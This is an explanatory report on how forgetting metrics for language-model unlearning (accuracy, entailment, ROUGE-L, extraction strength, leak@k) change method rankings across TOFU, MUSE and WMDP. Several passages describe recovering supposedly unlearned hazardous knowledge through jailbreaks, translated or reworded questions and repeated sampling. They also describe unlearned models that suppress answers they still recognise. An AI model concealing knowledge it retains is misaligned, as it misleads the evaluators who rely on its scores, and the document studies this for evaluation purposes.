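# How the choice of forgetting metric decides which language model unlearning method wins

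## What has to be settled before forgetting is scored

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of some training data from a trained model while preserving its other abilities. Researchers first developed it for privacy rules such as the "right to be forgotten", and the early work mostly concerned image models. Large language models widened the demand because they can repeat parts of the web text they learned from word for word, and can answer questions about private people, copyrighted novels and dangerous pathogens. Deleting a document from the training data does not affect a model that has already learned from it, so the developer has to change the model or its output.

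Comparing unlearning methods requires a forgetting metric, which is any score of how much of the unwanted influence is gone. Researchers have proposed dozens, and these often rank different methods first. Part of the difference comes from choices made before scoring a model, about what it should lose, what it should keep, and what a perfect result would look like.

### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained model

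The forget set is the training examples or knowledge that a model should lose. The retain set is the data whose influence should stay unchanged, which in the simplest case is all the training data outside the forget set. The retrained model, which many papers call the "retain model", is trained the same way as the original model but on the retain set alone. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal of unlearning as a model that behaves like the retrained model. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, formalizes this goal as finding the output distribution closest to the retrained model's among all those a method can reach.

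Utility is how well the model still performs on everything it should not forget. Without a utility score, a method could score well on forgetting by ruining the model. In *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the simplest unlearning method was applied to a set of news articles, and the model's score on questions about those articles fell to 0. Its score on the articles it should have kept also fell, from 55.2 out of 100 to 0. Researchers measure utility in different ways. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses the harmonic mean of nine numbers, so a single value near zero makes the combined score low, while studies of hazardous knowledge usually report accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

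The same scores also help decide which version of a method enters a ranking. Lee and colleagues stop unlearning after the first pass through the data that leaves utility below the retrained model's, or after ten passes if none does. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) describes trying several settings of each method and keeping the one with the best harmonic mean of utility and a forgetting metric. With a different forgetting metric, another version of the same method might have appeared in the results table.

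Retraining a large commercial model without the data to be forgotten is usually impractical. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the computation required and the need for the full training set. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) adds that most developers of open models do not publish their training data, and that a model may have learned one fact from many documents, which makes it hard to find everything to leave out. The retrained model, which is the ideal reference, is therefore unavailable in most cases where people want unlearning.

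Small benchmarks avoid this problem by adding the knowledge through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small collection of text. The experimenter starts with a base model that has not been trained on the forget set. They fine-tune one copy on the forget set and the retain set together to produce the model to unlearn from, and another copy on the retain set only to produce the retrained model. Maini and colleagues ran their experiments on two graphics processors and fine-tuned for five passes over the data. Lee and colleagues used eight processors, on which a fine-tuning step over 65,536 tokens (word fragments) took about 4.1 seconds. At that rate, five passes over their retain set of news articles, which has 1.6 million tokens, would take less than ten minutes.

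Knowledge that a model gains from a few passes of fine-tuning over a small collection of text may not be stored the way knowledge from its original training is. This fine-tuning can also damage the model. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) found in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* that fine-tuning on two benchmarks that add knowledge this way substantially lowered the models' accuracy at following instructions before any unlearning had begun.

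### The methods in the rankings

Most unlearning methods minimise the sum of a forget loss, which pushes the model away from the forget set, and a weighted retain loss, which preserves its behaviour on other data. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared software library, implements nine methods that recur throughout published comparisons.

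Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so each step makes the correct text less probable. The loss has no stopping condition, and Zhang and colleagues found that the method soon leads to what they call catastrophic collapse, where the model produces gibberish. GradDiff, short for gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set to counteract this.

NPO (negative preference optimization) adapts preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It treats the forget set's answers as rejected and uses no preferred ones. The update for each example starts as strong as in gradient ascent and weakens as the answer becomes less probable than it was under the original model. SimNPO drops this comparison with the original model and adjusts for answer length instead. The SimNPO paper argues that the comparison makes NPO waste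 training effort on examples the model had barely memorised.

UNDIAL takes the model's own predictions, lowers the scores of the tokens it should unlearn by a set amount, and trains the model to reproduce the adjusted predictions as a fixed target (*UNDIAL*, 2024). RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) acts on the network's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. It steers a middle layer's activations towards a random vector on forget-set text and keeps them close to their original values on harmless text.

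The remaining methods train the model to give different answers to the forget set's questions. IdkNLL uses ordinary training to teach the model to answer "I don't know" or a similar phrase. IdkDPO uses preference pairs, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the true one as the rejected answer. AltPO, which Dorna and colleagues list among the methods built on alternative data, trains on substitute answers.

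None of the nine methods trains directly towards the retrained model, which would not exist in practice. The models they produce behave quite differently, giving refusals, invented answers or noise, and a score that counts one of these as success may count another as failure.

### Four benchmarks

TOFU is the most controlled of the common benchmarks. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, so no base model can know anything about them in advance. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. Utility tests cover subjects increasingly far from the forget set, from the remaining invented authors to real authors to general facts about the world. TOFU was still in use in late 2026 because retraining a model for it takes little compute and Dorna and colleagues have published retrained models.

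MUSE uses real text, with BBC news articles in one half and the Harry Potter novels in the other. Its retain sets are further news articles and pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki. The original training data of its base models did not include the forget set, so MUSE too comes with retrained models. It scores six properties. Three matter to the people who own the data: no reproduced text, no knowledge of the content, and no sign that the model was trained on it. The other three matter to the company that runs the model: preserved utility, the ability to handle large deletion requests, and the ability to handle repeated ones.

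*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security that are close to dangerous knowledge but leave out the most sensitive parts. The questions are used only for testing. For training, the forget set consists of papers and documents on the same subjects, and the usual retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports results from the same arrangement. Li and colleagues preferred Wikitext because retain text closer to the subject tended to bring the unlearned knowledge back. But their unlearned model also lost much of its ordinary knowledge of virology and computer security, because general articles do little to help a model separate hazardous material from textbook material.

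RWKU targets 200 famous people, with 13,131 test items that include fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and adversarial prompts. It also has 11,379 items that test neighbouring knowledge, which the model should keep. Jin and colleagues supply only the person's name and the model, with no forget set or retain set for training. Their solution is to have the model write texts about the person and then use those texts for unlearning.

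WMDP and RWKU both start from models as their developers released them. This is closer to real use than planting knowledge in a model first, but it leaves no retrained model to compare the unlearned one with.

### Three aims a score can serve

The simplest aim is that the model no longer gives the information. This aim concerns only the outputs, so a refusal to answer counts as forgetting. A stricter aim is that the model behaves like one that never saw the forget set, which is the definition Zhang and colleagues start from. The third aim is that nobody can recover the information from the weights, the stored numbers that make up the model, either by briefly retraining it or by examining its activations.

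A model can meet one of these aims and miss the others. A model that answers every question about an invented author with "I don't know" reveals nothing about that author. But a retrained model, having been trained on thousands of confident answers about other authors, would probably make something up, so the refusal marks the author as a target of unlearning. Resembling the retrained model does not guarantee removal either. Ren and colleagues formally define unlearning in terms of output distributions, and they include even methods that only add instructions to the prompt. Such a method could in principle match the retrained model's answers exactly without changing any weights.

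Which aim is the right one depends on who is asking.

For hazardous knowledge, Ren and colleagues suggest that holding back the output may be enough. Li and colleagues want the knowledge removed, because users can get past trained refusals with jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat them), but can't extract knowledge the model lacks. These positions are closer than they look, because the right standard depends largely on what access users have. If a company only answers queries, the information needs to stay hidden under determined questioning. If it lets customers fine-tune the model, or publishes the weights, the information also needs to be unrecoverable. Resemblance to a model retrained without the information hardly matters here, since no one is harmed if the unlearned model does worse than the retrained one on bioweapons questions.

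Privacy deletion is different because the model has to behave like one that never saw the deleted record. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient who has asked for their record to be removed from a diagnostic model. An outsider who can tell that the record was once in the training data can connect the patient with the disease, even if the model never repeats any of it. Either unusual familiarity or unusual unfamiliarity with the record would give this away. The law may also require removal from the weights. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and Ren and colleagues think that compliance may require strong guarantees of removal.

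Copyright falls somewhere between. A publisher's most immediate concern is that the model stop reproducing the text. An author may also want it to stop answering questions about the book. But some complaints are about the training itself, as when the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles. Stopping the model from quoting the articles does not resolve that complaint, though making it behave as if it had never trained on them comes closer.

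### One set of scores, two winners

An invented example shows how the choice of aim affects a ranking. A knowledge score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model's answers about the forget set are closer to the truth. The retrained model scores 0.31 despite having no knowledge of the material, because it can guess and a wrong answer often shares words with the right one. In the news half of MUSE, the real retrained model scored 33.1 out of 100 on questions about articles it had never seen.

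Three unlearning methods, A, B and C, start from the same model.

| Method | Knowledge score | Gap to the retrained model (0.31) | Place if lowest wins | Place if closest wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.29 below | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.01 below | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.24 above | 3 | 2 |

A ranks first under "lowest wins" but last under "closest to retrained", where B ranks first and A falls behind a method that left much of the knowledge easily accessible. The models and their answers are the same in both columns. Real rankings also reverse in this way.

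C under-unlearns, meaning that it stops short of the retrained model's behaviour on the forget set, and A over-unlearns, meaning that it goes past that behaviour. A model that simply didn't know the answers would score 0.31, so to score 0.02, A has to miss even the answers it could have guessed, perhaps because it refuses or because its output has broken down. Over-unlearning describes behaviour on the forget set only, and A might still do perfectly well on everything else. Fan and colleagues, in the SimNPO paper, use the similar word "over-forgetting" for a loss of utility, which often accompanies over-unlearning but is separate from it.

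For a developer worried about hazardous knowledge, A is the natural choice as long as its utility holds up. Someone handling a privacy deletion should prefer B, since A's unusual refusals could reveal that there was something to delete. If the requirement is that nobody can recover the information from the weights, the table isn't enough to choose between them, because it only measures the models' answers. Whether they refuse like A or make well-placed guesses like B, both models could still contain knowledge that a few steps of retraining would bring back.

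## Scoring by accuracy on question sets

Multiple-choice accuracy is the easiest forgetting metric to compute and, for hazardous knowledge, still the usual one. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) lists accuracy on WMDP's questions as that benchmark's standard measure of unlearning. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) adds a multiple-choice version of TOFU, with ten questions on each of the 200 invented authors. In these tests, lower accuracy counts as more forgetting.

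### From probabilities to a percentage

Each WMDP question has four options. The evaluation software gives the model the question and the lettered options, then checks how probable the model makes each letter as the next token. It counts the most probable letter as the answer, even if the model would have written something else. Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.01%, 0.04%, 0.02% and 0.03%, and the other 99.9% goes to other tokens. The software still records B. The test takes little effort to run because nobody has to read any text.

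A model that knows nothing gets 25% on average, and Li and colleagues present a fall to that level as successful unlearning. They argue that a low score means the model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. They are more careful about high scores, since a model may know the separate facts but be unable to combine them into the steps of making a weapon.

Raw accuracy understates how much an unlearned model has lost, because guessing alone gets about 25% of four-choice questions right. If a model can answer a fraction *k* of the questions without guessing and guesses evenly on the rest, its accuracy is *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (*a* − 0.25)/0.75. Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 73.2% of WMDP's biology questions right in *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a forum post that tested several unlearned versions of it. By this formula, it could answer 64%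 without guessing. A version unlearned with RMU got 28.1% right, which gives an estimate of 4%. Raw accuracy therefore fell by 62%, while the estimated share answered without guessing fell by 94%. The correction never changes the models' ranking, because a higher accuracy always gives a higher estimate.

The formula also assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that could rule out two options on every question and guessed between the other two would get 50%, which the formula would convert to knowing a third of the answers. General knowledge of biology is often enough to rule out an option. A model that had never seen the hazardous documents might therefore score well above 25%, and a method that lowers a model's score to 25% may be over-unlearning. WMDP has no model retrained without those documents to show what the right score is.

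### How many questions it takes

The standard error of an accuracy *a* on *n* questions is the square root of *a*(1 − *a*)/*n*, and the 95% margin of error is about twice that. Many comparisons use only the biology part of WMDP, which has fewer questions than the full set and therefore a wider margin.

| Questions | Where such a number arises | 95% margin at 25% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3,668 | All of WMDP | ±1.4 points |
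| 1,000 | A round figure for one large subject | ±2.7 points |
| 200 | Multiple-choice TOFU, 20 authors to forget | ±6 points |
| 20 | Multiple-choice TOFU, 2 authors to forget | ±19 points |

These margins matter because successful methods score close together, just above chance. In the forum post, GradDiff scored 26.4%, NPO 26.8%, a variant of NPO 27.2% and RMU 28.1%. On a thousand or so questions, a spread of 1.7 points is too small to rank them. Because all the models answer the same questions, counting those on which two models differ can give a somewhat more precise comparison than their overall scores do, but published tables rarely include that count.

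GradDiff's first place means little in any case, because the same model scored 24.9% on MMLU, about what random guessing would get on a test that also has four options per question. The model had lost its general ability to answer questions, not just its knowledge of biology.

### Scores below chance

A model that knows nothing should score near chance, because it can't consistently avoid right answers without recognising them. On a thousand questions, an accuracy of 10% is more than ten standard errors below chance, so ignorance alone can't explain it. The model may still recognise the right option but have learned to avoid it. This is suppression, and anyone who noticed the pattern could use it to narrow down the answer. When the test requires a written answer, a simpler explanation is that refusals and gibberish count as wrong, so a model that rarely answers can score close to zero whatever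 it knows.

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) separated these effects by also reporting accuracy on only the questions a model answered. They compared RMU with LLMU, an early method that combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on other text. The table gives their percentages for WMDP's biology questions. Dividing the first column by the third gives the share of questions answered.

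| Model and method | Accuracy | Questions answered | Accuracy when answering | Best accuracy after changing the questions' form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU | 3.0 | 5 | 59.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama, RMU | 10.8 | 36 | 29.6 | 21.3 |
| Zephyr, LLMU | 18.5 | 27 | 68.9 | 25.4 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 14.6 | 37 | 39.1 | 29.3 |

On Llama, LLMU wins clearly on overall accuracy, at 3%, but it answered only about one question in twenty. It got 59% of those right, which is far above guessing even if they were the easier ones. RMU got 29.6% of the questions it answered right, which is close to guessing, so it ranks first by accuracy when answering.

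The last column shows accuracy after whichever simple change to the questions raised it most. Doshi and Stickland put five solved questions from an unrelated subject before each question, translated the questions, replaced technical terms with common words, or rewrote the questions in other forms, such as poems. The ranking of the two methods reversed on both base models, with LLMU losing its lead on Llama and gaining one on Zephyr.

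Some of these rises came from the model answering more questions, with little extra knowledge. RMU's accuracy on Zephyr doubled to 29.3% when the questions were in Hindi, but the model answered about 91% of them, and its accuracy on those it answered fell from 39% to 32%. After correction for guessing, it knew about 6% of the answers, compared with 55% for the original model. By contrast, LLMU on Llama scored 37.4% in Hindi, which corresponds to knowing 17% of the answers, too much to attribute to luck. On the cybersecurity questions, translation into Farsi raised LLMU's accuracy from 1.0% to 17.8%. Doshi and Stickland report this as a rise of 1,750%, but the model was still below chance.

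The low starting points were partly due to selection. For most of their models, Doshi and Stickland tried settings until they found a version with accuracy below 20% and acceptable utility, so they were choosing models that already scored below chance. Reporting the best of many rewordings also favours lucky results, and later metrics based on worst-case rewording have the same problem. Neither problem undermines their main point that a model can fail a question in one form and answer it in another.

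### Twelve methods and two ways of answering

A model answering a reworded multiple-choice question still chooses among given options. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what unlearned models write when they have to produce the answer themselves. It covers twelve methods, all applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP's biosecurity texts as the forget set.

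The methods fall into three families. Divergence-driven methods push the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones. They include GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and two versions of NPO designed to withstand later retraining, NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM. Representation misalignment methods, which include RMU and its relatives RR, RMU+LAT and TAR, disturb the model's internal activations. Rejection-based methods teach the model to decline to answer. They include DPO (called IdkDPO in other comparisons), IDK+AP, which trains refusals on the forget set and normal answers elsewhere, and ELM, which trains the model to answer as the original would if told to play a novice.

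The entailment rate is the share of written answers that imply the correct answer, as judged by a separate model trained to decide whether one statement implies another. A lower rate again counts as more forgetting. Fan and colleagues call this measure the entailment score, or ES, but this report uses "entailment rate" because ES stands for extraction strength, a measure of memorised text, in other papers.

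In one of their examples, the question asks about a risk of obtaining virions, which are complete virus particles, and the right answer is option B, "Re-creating dangerous pathogens". The original model picks B and writes it out. After unlearning with either NPO or RMU, the model picks D, so multiple choice records the same success for both methods, but their written answers differ. The NPO model repeats the string "@nate". The RMU model writes "it is not the way it is added by someone", which uses English words but doesn't answer the question.

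The difference comes from the probabilities the models assign to the answer letters. NPO pushes the probabilities of A, B, C and D close to zero and makes them almost equal, while meaningless tokens get much higher probabilities. The NPO model then picks D because its probability is slightly higher than the other three. RMU keeps the four probabilities in roughly their original range but changes their order.

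| Family | Accuracy on multiple choice | Entailment rate | Place with utility included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence-driven | Generally lowest | Generally lowest | Third (best method: SimNPO) |
| Representation misalignment | In between, with RMU level with NPO | Generally higher than divergence-driven | First (best method: RMU) |
| Rejection-based | Highest | Varies widely, with DPO lowest | Second (best method: DPO) |

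Rejection-based methods gain the most when scoring moves from multiple choice to written answers, where refusals such as DPO's count in their favour. They look weakest on multiple choice, partly because that test can't record a refusal. A model can learn to write "I don't know" while still giving the correct letter the highest probability, and the software will mark it correct. The forum post's figure for IDK+AP, 35.2%, fits this pattern.

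Accuracy can't separate the methods at the top of the ranking. Fan and colleagues measured 28% for NPO and 27% for RMU, but the forum post, which used a different RMU model, reports the opposite order.

Divergence-driven methods lead on both forgetting scores and lose that lead only when utility is also measured. Gibberish implies nothing, so an NPO model that writes "@nate" does very well on the entailment rate. Fan and colleagues exposed the problem by adding two tests that require written output, one on following instructions and one on school mathematics. NPO did much worse than RMU on these tests, while DPO stayed close to the original model on both. MMLU scores had already shown some of NPO's weakness, with 46% for NPO against 60% for RMU, but not DPO's advantage, since DPO's score was not clearly better than those of the divergence-driven methods.

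The written test is only partly open-ended, because the model still sees the right answer among the four options. Each prompt begins with two worked examples that give a letter and an option, such as "C. tiger", to keep the model's output within those options so that the entailment model can judge it reliably. The comparison shows how a model performs when it has to write a clear choice, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would reveal in conversation. Studies of conversation usually rely on an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the reply.

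Multiple-choice accuracy can also overstate a model's knowledge. In a small sample of questions that the forum post's RMU model answered correctly both before and after an attempt to restore its knowledge, the text it generated contradicted its choice or made no sense in 37% of cases. The figure for the original Llama was about 7%.

### A case for the simple score

The best evidence in favour of accuracy comes from *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, in which Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025) set out to replace it. Their framework, UNCD, uses cognitive diagnosis, a method from education research that estimates how well a student has mastered each concept from the questions they get right and wrong. UNCD treats every model as a student, including versions saved partway through unlearning. The test has about 34,000 questions on cyberattack techniques, written by GPT-4o and checked by seven doctoral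 students, and about 2,000 on harmless computer science.

Lang and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to each of two base models. Across the results, plain accuracy correlated at 0.93 with average estimated mastery, and at 0.96 when they used another diagnosis model. On Llama-3-8B, accuracy and estimated mastery put the eight methods in almost the same order, with one version of NPO moving from seventh place to fifth and two others dropping a place each. The correlation fell to 0.66 when GPT-4o estimated mastery from about a hundred questions.

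The mastery estimates come from the same kind of answer logs as the accuracy scores, which makes their high agreement less surprising. If a model suppressed its knowledge on the exam, both measures would underestimate what it knows. The result therefore supports only the claim that a more elaborate analysis of multiple-choice answers seldom changes which unlearning method wins.

Overall accuracy doesn't show which topics the winning model has forgotten. Two Llama models scored 56.3% and 57.4%, but one had mainly lost a single topic, the preparation of resources for an attack, while the other had weakened across several. Another model fell to 16.8% overall yet kept some proficiency in collecting data from a victim's systems. Reporting accuracy by topic would reveal part of this without extra testing, since even the smallest cyberattack topic in the exam has about a thousand questions.

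In the same results, several models scored below chance, getting between 10% and 18% of the cyberattack questions right. Refusals cannot explain this, because Lang and colleagues used the highest-probability rule, under which a refusal does not lower the score. For plain gradient ascent on Llama, a broken model seems a likelier explanation than suppression. The method also lowered accuracy on the harmless computer science questions to 16%, and the resulting model had an MMLU score of 28.6%, close to chance, and the lowest possible fluency score. Such a model may keep choosing the same letter on an exam where that letter is seldom correct. Publishing how often each letter is right, and how often the model picks it, would show whether this happened.

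### When the cheap score is enough

Accuracy is most reliable when it stays high after unlearning. In UNCD's exam, RMU lowered Llama's accuracy only from 62.0% to 58.7%, using settings carried over from a different base model. That result is enough to show that the knowledge is still there. A developer with many candidate models can therefore use multiple-choice questions to quickly discard those that still score high.

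Accuracy also works for comparing versions of one method during tuning, as long as utility holds and the text remains readable. Such versions tend to fail in the same way, so a change in accuracy is more likely to reflect a change in knowledge. This assumption doesn't hold across families of methods, where a refusal, a reordered set of letters and a stream of "@nate" can all produce the same accuracy.

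Accuracy on a question set can't decide between models that all score close to 25%. If users will only see the model's replies, someone should read a sample of them and try the questions in other forms. If the weights will be public, a model that scores low on a question set still needs further testing.

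## Scoring by how much of the original text comes back

Verbatim scores compare a model's output, or the probabilities behind it, with the original text. Unlike a multiple-choice test, they can show whether the model still writes out passages it learned from. They work well for complaints about copied text. Researchers also use them on benchmarks such as TOFU to judge whether a model still knows a fact, but they are less dependable for that purpose.

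### The probability of the true answer

The simplest of these scores needs no generated text. The evaluator gives the model a question *q* followed by the true answer *a*, and records the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer. The product of these is the probability of the whole answer, P(*a*|*q*). Longer answers usually have lower probabilities, so Maini and colleagues raise the product to the power 1/|*a*|, where |*a*| is the number of tokens in the answer. This gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.12 and a score of 0.9.

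This averaging can hide a low probability on the token that carries the fact. Suppose a model gives that token a probability of 0.001 and the other 19 tokens in the answer 0.99 each. It would write the true answer less than once in a thousand attempts, yet its score is 0.70. A second model that gave every token 0.6 would score 0.60 and look more unlearned, even though it would be 600 times as likely to reveal the fact on reaching the key token.

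### Overlap with the original wording

ROUGE-L compares the model's text with a reference text by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the reference, and precision is the length divided by the number of words in the model's text. The F1 version is the harmonic mean of the two.

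Lee and colleagues measure verbatim memorization in MUSE by giving the model the opening tokens of each passage in the forget set and averaging the ROUGE-L F1 between its continuations and the real ones. The table shows some of their results for news articles, out of 100, beside the scores for questions about the same articles.

| Model | Verbatim score | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 |
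| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with ordinary training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 |
| NPO with retain-set predictions held near the original's | 26.9 | 49.0 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 |

The retrained model still scores 20.8, because any two pieces of news writing share some common words in the same order. If the lowest score wins, NPO alone comes first, although its model also lost all its utility. If the score closest to the retrained model's wins, Who's Harry Potter comes first. This method shifts the model's predictions away from those of a copy trained further on the forget set.

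A model trained using NPO with retain-set training almost never reproduces the articles, but it still answers questions about them much better than the retrained model does. The verbatim score alone does not show this difference.

TOFU uses ROUGE-L recall on the answers to its questions, which creates a different problem. In the ten-word reference answer "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", only the last two words state the fact being tested.

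| Model's answer | Reference words matched | Recall | Gives the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Romance | 8 | 0.8 | No |
| Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction | 5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Historical Fiction | 2 | 0.2 | Yes |

The wrong answer gets the highest score because it copies the template of the reference. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) show the same problem in a real model, which answered this question with "fantasy" and scored 0.8. Dorna and colleagues warn that ROUGE recall may pick up such templates in TOFU's wordy answers, whereas MUSE's answers are usually a word or a short phrase. This weakness is one reason to use an LLM judge instead.

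A model that has never seen the TOFU data doesn't score zero on it either. Maini and colleagues found that before any training on the invented authors, Llama-2-7B had a ROUGE-L recall of 0.36 on questions about them, and the smaller Phi-1.5 had 0.44. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) later used NPO to unlearn 20 of the authors from a fine-tuned Phi-1.5 and measured 0.22. That is half of Phi-1.5's score before it was trained on them, which suggests over-unlearning.

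### Exact memorization and extraction strength

Two other scores use the model's most probable token at each position of the true answer. For each prediction, the evaluator supplies the question and the true tokens so far, so a wrong prediction at one position doesn't carry over to the next. Dorna and colleagues' definitions amount to the following, where *x* is the question, *y* is the true answer and |*y*| is its length in tokens.

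Exact memorization = (number of positions where the model's most probable next token is the true one) / |*y*|

Extraction strength = 1 − *k*/|*y*|, where *k* is the smallest number of true tokens the model needs before it completes the rest of *y* exactly

If a model gets only token 15 of a 20-token answer wrong, it predicts 19 of the 20 tokens correctly, so exact memorization is 19/20 = 0.95. For the model to complete the answer exactly, the evaluator has to supply the first 15 tokens, including the one it gets wrong, so extraction strength is 1 − 15/20 = 0.25.

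Exact memorization depends only on how many errors the model makes, while extraction strength depends only on where the last error falls. The model completes the text exactly from a given point if and only if it makes no errors after that point. Extraction strength therefore never exceeds exact memorization, and a single pass over the true answer is enough to compute both.

| Wrong tokens in a 20-token answer | Exact memorization | Extraction strength |
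|---|---|---|
| Token 1 only | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Token 15 only | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Token 20 only | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Tokens 1 to 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose one unlearning method changes only the final token of each 20-token answer and another scrambles the first ten. The second has forgotten far more by exact memorization (0.50 against 0.95), but the first wins by extraction strength, with a perfect score of 0.

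Which score is better depends on where the fact appears in the answer. Many TOFU answers restate the question and put the fact near the end, as the Carmen Montenegro answer does, so one late error may mean the fact is gone. But if the answer is "Leadership is the main subject of Ji-Yeon Park's books", a model that predicts every word correctly except the last, where it predicts "novels", has an extraction strength of 0 even though its first word reveals the fact.

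The gap is wider for long passages. If a model gets every fiftieth token of a 1,000-token page wrong, including the last, its exact memorization is 0.98 but its extraction strength is 0, even though an author would recognise the page at once. Extraction strength was still the most reliable score in tests of the metrics by Dorna and colleagues and by Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*.

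### One greedy answer or many sampled ones

Exact memorization and extraction strength depend only on which token the model ranks as most probable at each step. ROUGE-L usually has the same limitation, because evaluators tend to generate the answer by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so gives the same text every time. Most deployed chatbots instead sample each token at random, in proportion to its probability.

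A small shift in probabilities can change the greedy answer. If unlearning lowers the probability of the token that carries the fact from 51% to 45% and raises that of a wrong token to 46%, greedy decoding gives the wrong answer, but a user who samples would still see the fact almost half the time. Maini and colleagues had already noted that a model can start answering wrongly under greedy decoding while assigning the true answer the same probability as before.

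Scholten and colleagues argued systematically that evaluators should score the whole distribution of answers. They tested a published version of Llama 2 whose developers had applied the Who's Harry Potter unlearning method, and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. With greedy decoding, the knowledge seemed to be gone. When they sampled answers instead, the upper bound on the probability of a leak was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

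In their experiments, that bound is a one-sided 99% confidence limit on the probability that the next sample will leak. A high bound reflects actual leaks, not just a cautious confidence level. With 1,024 samples, their usual number, a question with no leaks would have a bound of about 0.45%, and a bound of 10% requires roughly 80 leaking answers.

Scholten and colleagues also showed that two unlearned models can have the same greedy ROUGE-L score on a TOFU question but very different spreads of sampled scores. Averaging the sampled scores doesn't solve this, because for gradient ascent and GradDiff the average was about the same as the greedy score even though individual answers varied considerably. Their summary score for use during development therefore adds twice the standard deviation to the mean.

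NPO results on TOFU from Reisizadeh and colleagues show that the average leak rate can stay nearly the same while the model's answers change. Under greedy decoding, the model leaked on 19% of the questions. Under sampling, it leaked 62% of the time on those questions and 11% of the time on the other 81%, which had looked safe. The two shifts nearly cancel, so the overall rate rises only from 19% to 20.5%.

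### Leak@k

A user who wants the information can simply ask again. Leak@k, which Reisizadeh and colleagues present in their ICML 2026 paper, measures the worst of *k* sampled answers to the same question:

leak@k = E[max(*S*₁, …, *S*ₖ)]

Each *S* is the score of one answer, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a complete one, and E is the average over random draws. *S* can be any score in that range, including ROUGE-L, the entailment test or an LLM judge's verdict. When *S* can only be 0 or 1, leak@k is the chance that at least one of the *k* answers leaks. If each answer leaks with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For example, if each answer has a 5% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of 32 answers leaks is about 81%.

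Reisizadeh and colleagues draw 200 answers per question and average the highest score across all subsets of *k* answers, which gives a steadier estimate than drawing exactly *k*. If *c* of *n* answers leak, the estimate is the share of *k*-answer subsets that contain at least one leak, or 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*). The procedure is fast on a small benchmark. For TOFU's 400 forget-set questions and a one-billion-parameter model, generating the answers took 10 minutes and scoring them took 30.

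The result depends on two sampling settings. Temperature controls how often the model picks less probable tokens, and top-p limits each choice to the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. On TOFU, top-p mattered more. At a top-p of 0.2, leaks hardly increased with *k* even at a high temperature. This makes sense because the model can choose only the most probable token whenever that token has a probability of at least 20%. A model can therefore look safe when tested at that setting but still leak when a user samples from the full distribution.

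### Whether the order changes with *k*

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods stays almost the same as *k* and the sampling settings change, and that it agrees with the ranking from greedy decoding. The table gives their TOFU results with both sampling settings at 1.0, using the entailment test to decide whether an answer leaks.

| Model | *k* = 1 | *k* = 8 | *k* = 64 | *k* = 128 |
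|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.844 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.565 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.786 | 0.835 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.712 | 0.764 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.692 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.496 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.480 | 0.602 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.123 | 0.149 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.041 |

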